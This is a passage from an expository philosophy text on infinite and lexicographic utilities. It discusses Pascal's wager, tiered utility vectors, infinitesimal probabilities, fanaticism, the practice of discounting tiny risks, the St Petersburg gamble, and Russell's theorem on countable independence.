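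Bartha replaces utilities with ratios called relative utilities. The utility of A relative to B is how far A is above some baseline outcome, divided by how far B is above it. It is infinite if any chance of A, however small, with the baseline otherwise, is better than B for certain. Bartha measures every option relative to the best outcome, which here is salvation. Salvation then has utility 1 and every earthly outcome has 0, so wagering for God has an expectation of p, the coin toss p/2 and wagering against God 0.

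When Bartha measures outcomes relative to salvation, he gets the numbers in the top tier of the two-tier version. To compare earthly goods, he measures them relative to another earthly good. He argues that this approach escapes Hájek's dilemma because it assigns salvation no fixed value and assumes no fixed number of levels. But his axioms include ordering and independence, so by Hausner's theorem, utility vectors can represent the same preferences, and the two approaches differ mainly in notation.

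Bartha thinks his approach is more flexible, and gives the example of two gods, Argle and Bargle. Both offer an endless life, but happiness at every moment is finite with Argle and infinite with Bargle. If Bargle's heaven belongs in a tier above Argle's, Bargle is the better bet however improbable he is. Bartha would rather have Argle's heaven for certain than a gamble between Bargle's heaven and a mortal life.

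Tiers can also express this preference if the top tier represents whether a person is saved and the second represents which heaven they reach. Argle's heaven is then (1, 0), Bargle's is (1, 1) and a mortal life is (0, 0). A 99 per cent chance of Bargle's heaven, with a mortal life otherwise, has the vector (0.99, 0.99), which is worse than a certainty of Argle's heaven because its top-tier value is lower. So a better heaven can be preferable without justifying any reduction in the chance of salvation, as long as the improvement belongs in a lower tier.

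### Infinitesimal chances of salvation

For ordinary probabilities, the choice between tiers and infinite numbers makes little difference. In surreal numbers, the vector (0.1, 20) becomes 0.1ω + 20, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. The hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic, give the same result. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a general theorem that lets one write tiers as powers of an infinitesimal ε, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The same vector then becomes 0.1 + 20ε.

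The systems differ if the probability of God's existence is infinitesimal. Hájek notes that one can invent infinitely many incompatible gods, and that someone with no reason to favour any of them might give each the same infinitesimal probability.

If salvation is worth ω, a 1/ω chance of it is worth 1/ω × ω = 1, the same as one unit of earthly value. The infinitesimal probability cancels the infinite payoff, so it would be rational to trade the chance for two units. But a larger infinitesimal chance, such as 1/√ω, is worth √ω, which is still infinite.

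Even an infinitesimal chance of a higher-tier good outranks any finite lower-tier good. For example, a 1/ω chance of salvation has the vector (1/ω, 0), which is better than (0, 1) or any other finite earthly good. The table compares the systems, with ε standing for the infinitesimal chance.

| System | Chance ε of salvation | One earthly unit | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | (ε, 0) | (0, 1) | The chance of salvation |
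| Surreal or hyperreal numbers, with salvation worth 1/ε | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Power series, with salvation worth 1 | ε | ε | Neither |
| Herzberg's scale, extended to infinitesimal chances | εI | 1 | The chance of salvation |

Bartha's relative utilities are omitted here because he excludes infinitesimal probabilities. In the power series, cancellation comes from the multiplication rule, since multiplying the value of salvation by an infinitesimal probability ε moves it down to the earthly tier. In Hájek's version, the product stays in the top tier.

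Chen and Rubio acknowledge that surreal utilities cannot represent some preferences for this reason. They describe Theresa, who gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4 and would not switch to Ra for any amount of money. Surreal utilities represent this preference correctly, but finite ones do not. If the gap between the two probabilities shrinks to 1/ω, however, Odin's advantage is worth only one earthly unit. Ra's followers could then win Theresa over by paying slightly more than that, whereas with two tiers no finite payment would be enough.

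The difference comes from the continuity axiom. Chen and Rubio keep a weaker form of it, in which the mixture of A and C that is exactly as good as B may involve an infinitesimal probability. Two-tier preferences violate even this weaker form. Because Hausner's theorem covers only real-valued probabilities, the two-tier approach must also assume, as Hájek does, that an infinitesimal gain in the top tier still outweighs everything below it.

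Neither treatment is right for everyone. Chen and Rubio also imagine a man with a ticket to salvation that he would not sell at any price. After seeing strong evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it but still would not give it away. Surreal numbers can represent this change by making the probability that the ticket is real infinitesimal. Two tiers make any chance of salvation worth more than any amount of money, so they cannot represent his willingness to sell.

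Pascal gives conflicting advice about bets with infinitely many chances of losing. In one passage he tells the reader to stake everything unless there is an infinity of chances of loss against the chance of gain, which Hájek reads as an exception for infinitesimal probabilities. In another, he recommends the bet even with "an infinity of chances, of which one only would be for you". Hájek considers the two-tier version the closest he can come to vindicating the second passage.

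Hájek doubts that any real person gives God an infinitesimal probability. If someone did, by spreading their belief evenly over infinitely many gods who each offer an equally good heaven only to their followers, surreal utilities could make a pleasant life without religion the best choice. With two tiers, following any of these gods would be better than following none. But the gods would all tie in the top tier, so the person would have to choose among them on earthly grounds.

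## Tiny chances still decide: fanaticism between and within tiers

With two tiers, a better chance of salvation is worth more than a worse one, but there is no limit to what a tiny improvement is worth. Suppose someone can choose between two lives, where the first number is the probability of salvation and the second is expected earthly value:

Comfortable life: (0.1, 1,000,000)

Miserable life: (0.1 + 10⁻²⁰, −1,000,000)

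The miserable life is better because it is ahead in the top tier by one chance in a hundred billion billion. Replacing the millions with trillions would not change this ranking. Anyone who puts a good in a higher tier is therefore committed to infinitarian fanaticism about it.

Baker's case of vast suffering set against small infinite chances works the same way with tiers. Let an infinite good have a top-tier value of 1 and an infinite evil −1. With some illustrative numbers, the three options are:

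| Option | Chance of infinite good | Chance of infinite evil | Otherwise | Utility vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | Suffering worth −10¹⁵ | (2 × 10⁻²⁰, about −10¹⁵) |
| Second | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | Suffering worth −10¹⁵ | (10⁻²⁰, about −10¹⁵) |
| Third | 0 | 0 | Happiness worth 10¹⁵ | (0, 10¹⁵) |

The third option ranks last, although it is certain to be wonderful and the other two are almost certain to be terrible. Baker used the case to object to a rule about infinite chances, but adds that lexicographic utilities also allow fanaticism.

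In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a distant future in which people are almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. They can spend their resources building a utopia or looking for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs any finite one, they will spend nearly all of their resources on the search. Each failure makes success less likely, but they have no reason to stop as long as the probability stays above zero.

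### What the lower tiers can do

Ranked utilities relieve the paralysis that Bostrom describes, in which the universe already contains infinite good and infinite evil and no act changes either total. He considers a two-step rule. The first step selects the acts that maximize the chance of an infinite good minus the chance of an infinite evil. If several acts tie, the second step compares their expected value assuming the world is finite.

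A small chance can also decide the ranking when there are two tiers. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the universe is finite, and that in a finite universe feeding the starving is worth 1,000 and genocide −1,000,000. Otherwise the universe contains infinite amounts of both good and evil, which counts as 0 in both tiers. If neither act affects the top tier, feeding the starving has the vector (0, 10) and genocide has (0, −10,000). The theory correctly ranks feeding the starving above genocide, even though the person is 99 per cent sure that no act can change the total. If the person were completely sure, the theory would not rank either act above the other.

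However, the tie in the top tier has to be exact. If feeding the starving made an infinite good less likely by 10⁻²⁰, its vector would be (−10⁻²⁰, 10) and genocide would rank higher. Bostrom argues that it would be almost miraculous if far-fetched possibilities always cancelled out, even though for every story in which an act leads to infinite good there is another in which it leads to infinite evil. Their probabilities would have to match to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond, but people base these probabilities on loose analogies, hunches and what various authorities have said.

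Exact ties are therefore rare, so the lower tiers almost never affect a choice. A defender can reply that strictly secondary concerns should work this way. Someone who cannot tell which option gives the better chance of a top-tier good should normally keep investigating, and consider lesser goods only when time runs out.

This position is consistent, but it treats having no idea which of two probabilities is higher as if it were believing that they are equal. Beckstead and Thomas worry that most of the time people cannot judge how their acts affect the chance of an infinite payoff, although hardly anything else matters. Lexicographic expected utility needs definite probabilities, so it offers such people little help.

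Perhaps the acts that do best on the top tier are usually sensible anyway. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping humanity to survive and flourish may be the best way to promote both finite and infinite goods, since a flourishing civilisation is more likely to find a way to infinite value if there is one. That would make the theory less alarming in practice, but the reasons for acting would still be strange. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

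### Rounding small risks down to zero

A more direct response is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* develops this idea for the moral view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Let a death have the vector (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1).

Suppose driving to a pharmacy for painkillers carries a one in 10 million risk of killing someone. The drive has the vector (−0.0000001, 0), which is worse than the headache's (0, −1), so driving to relieve a friend's headache is wrong. Driving would be wrong even if it relieved a billion headaches. Yet most people would make the drive without hesitating.

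Chad Lee-Stronach's 2018 defence of lexical priorities deals with this by leaving very improbable outcomes out of the description of the choice. Smith puts the same idea into the decision rule. For each act, one discards every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and calculates the vectors as usual. With a threshold of one in 5 million, the drive has the vector (0, 0) and beats the headache. Smith claims only that people may ignore such risks, not that they must.

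Smith's version keeps a record of the discarded outcomes, which matters when the evidence changes. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and outcomes with probabilities below 0.001 are ignored. The third outcome is then ignored at first. If the person learns that the first outcome will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, and it has to be counted.

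Ranked utilities solve the problem of ties but give up continuity. Rounding small probabilities down to zero then solves the problem of small risks, but it gives up independence as well. A headache is better than a death, so independence requires a one in 10 million chance of a headache to be better than the same chance of a death, if nothing bad happens otherwise. After rounding, both are worth (0, 0). Continuity still fails, since the drive goes from better than the headache to worse as the risk crosses the threshold. Rounding only moves this jump from zero risk to a risk of one in 5 million, where it is harder to justify.

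Beckstead and Thomas consider a gentler version that uses extreme, improbable outcomes only to break ties. This would rank the small chance of a headache above the small chance of a death. But saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold would be no better than saving one life with a probability just over it.

Rounding down small probabilities also does not help with the choice between the comfortable and the miserable life. Salvation has a probability of about one tenth in both, well above any reasonable threshold, so the rule leaves the small difference between the two probabilities in place.

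Another problem, Smith finds, is that whether a risk counts depends on how one divides up the outcomes. In one example, someone picks a pill at random for a friend from a pile of 10 million, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If picking a poisoned pill is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million and it counts. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so none of them counts. If every painkiller is a separate outcome too, all 10 million outcomes fall below the threshold, leaving nothing to calculate with. Ordinary and lexicographic expected utility avoid this because splitting an outcome into parts does not change its total contribution.

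Lee-Stronach responds by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the act's most likely outcome. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

Smith's own answer is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would call for a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car kills someone on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as failed brakes. Picking the one poisoned pill from a pile needs no such explanation. The driver may therefore ignore the risk of killing someone, while a person picking a pill must take the risk of poison into account. When a normal outcome is divided into more specific ones, at least one of them is also normal, so at least one outcome always counts, and beyond a certain point further division makes no difference.

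This version drops the assumption in Hausner's axioms that only outcomes and their probabilities matter. A pile with one poisoned pill in 10 million carries the same risk of death as the drive, yet the two get different verdicts. This version also leaves much of the fanaticism in place. Even if only one pill in a billion were poisoned, handing over a pill from the pile would be worse than any number of headaches. Smith also acknowledges that an abnormal outcome can still be quite probable, so people might be entitled to ignore a serious risk. The proposal settles little about Pascal's wager, because believers and atheists disagree about whether God's existence would be abnormal in this sense.

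### Fanaticism within the top tier

Fanaticism can also arise between goods of the same kind. In Hájek's version of the wager, salvation has a value of 1 and nothing in its tier is better. But if one heaven can be worth three times as much as another, perhaps some other heaven can be worth 2 million times as much. A one in a million chance of that heaven has a top-tier expectation of 2, compared with 1 for a guarantee of the lesser heaven. The theory then recommends giving up the guaranteed heaven for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. If there is no limit to how good a heaven can be, then for any probability above zero, some heaven is good enough to justify the gamble. This is fanaticism in the ordinary sense, and the lower tiers have no influence on it.

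Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it looks. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and dies that night.

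To refuse the final ticket, the person must either refuse some trade along the way or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it implies that one of the trades should be refused. On such a theory, a slight fall in the probability of a prize sometimes outweighs any increase in its size. Under expected utility theory, this means utility has an upper limit, and the prizes in the later trades are already close to it.

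Such a limit has odd effects even at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very near the limit. Consider two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10¹⁰ happy years | An hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10⁸⁰ happy years | An hour and one second of misery |

The first bet can be better because the extra second of misery matters more than the additional years. In moral cases, a limit also makes the value of helping people depend on how much good exists elsewhere. If past events in remote galaxies had brought the world close to the limit, relieving poverty on Earth would have almost no value.

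This second objection has little force if the top tier measures one person's salvation, because Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, which suggests a natural maximum. The objection is much stronger if the tier measures how many people are saved. Baker endorses Bradley Monton's point that one can always add more people to the calculation, and that their well-being matters just as much as everyone else's. On that view, the tier has no natural maximum.

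Accepting fanaticism about finite goods has a drawback too, because it leads to infinitarian fanaticism. If a tiny chance of some vast finite good is better than a modest good for certain, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this argument doesn't depend on expected utility theory. It assumes only that an infinite good is better than a finite one, that improving a possible outcome does not make a gamble worse, and that "better than" is transitive.

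### The St Petersburg gamble

Unlimited utilities also allow a gamble that is better than each of its own possible outcomes. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing without heads, its expected value to her would be

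½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

The full gamble is better than each of these shortened ones, so Lin values it above any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay a finite sum.

A higher tier can't supply the missing value. Suppose true love is worth more to Lin than any amount of money. Keeping it is better than exchanging it for the gamble, since every prize in the gamble is worth less. The gamble is therefore better than every sum of money but worse than anything else that is better than every sum of money. No outcome can have exactly that value, whether one writes utilities as real numbers, surreal numbers or vectors.

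Lin's preferences can also cost her money. She owns a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game and to add $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, so the offer seems worthwhile. On the stranger's doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home with it, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

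### Russell's theorem

Lin's preferences can satisfy the ordinary independence axiom, but they violate a stronger version that applies to infinitely many cases at once. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, works out what this stronger axiom implies without assuming continuity.

Countable independence applies to two lists of lotteries, A₁, A₂, A₃, … and B₁, B₂, B₃, …, in which each A is at least as good as the B with the same number. If we combine the lotteries in each list into one lottery, using the same probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … for both lists, the combined A lottery must be at least as good as the combined B lottery. It must be better if at least one A with a positive probability is better than its counterpart. With finite lists, this is equivalent to ordinary independence.

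The argument for the stronger axiom is much the same as that for the weaker one. The decision theorist Leonard Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and also if the Democrats won, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. This reasoning seems to hold even when there are infinitely many possible results. Russell and Isaacs observe that even looking out of a window answers a question with infinitely many possible answers. Some philosophers reject arguments like Lin's wasted trip because they think choices at different times need not be consistent, but that objection applies equally to the same kind of argument for ordinary independence.

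Russell proves that preferences which rank all lotteries satisfy countable independence if and only if utility vectors of a certain kind represent them. Every entry in these vectors lies between −1 and 1, and their positions are labeled by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 1, 2, 3, … comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Here ω is a position in the vector, not the size of a reward. Any collection of ordinals has a first member, so two different vectors always have a first position at which they differ.

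Countable independence implies that no gamble is better than every one of its outcomes. Suppose a gamble G gives outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and G is better than each of them. Combining copies of G with those probabilities gives G. If we replace the first copy with x₁, the second with x₂, and so on, each outcome is worse than the copy it replaces, so by countable independence the resulting gamble is worse than G. But the resulting gamble is G, which can't be worse than itself.

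This rules out unlimited utilities within a tier. If there were no limit, a gamble could offer a series of prizes, each at least twice as good as the one before, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The St Petersburg gamble is an example, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on, each adding $1 to the expectation. Eight of the prizes after the third add $8 to the expectation, which equals the third prize, and infinitely many others add still more. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so the gamble is better than any of its possible outcomes.

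For a similar reason, tiers cannot ascend forever. Suppose there were an endless series of goods, each infinitely better than the last. A gamble with a ½ chance of the first, a ¼ chance of the second and so on would again be better than any of its outcomes, because each outcome is infinitely worse than others the gamble might yield. There could still be a good above salvation, as Hájek suggested, and another above that, but the series would have to end. Tiers can descend forever, with each good infinitely less important than the one before. Ordinary independence is less restrictive, and McCarthy and colleagues' version of Hausner's theorem allows orders with no top tier.

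Countable independence therefore rules out the St Petersburg gamble but allows infinite differences in value. Russell concludes that, under this principle, rational people avoid the difficulties of unbounded utilities but not those of Pascal's wager. Countable independence limits utilities within each tier but leaves the tiers infinitely far apart, so a 10⁻²⁰ chance of salvation still beats the best earthly life.
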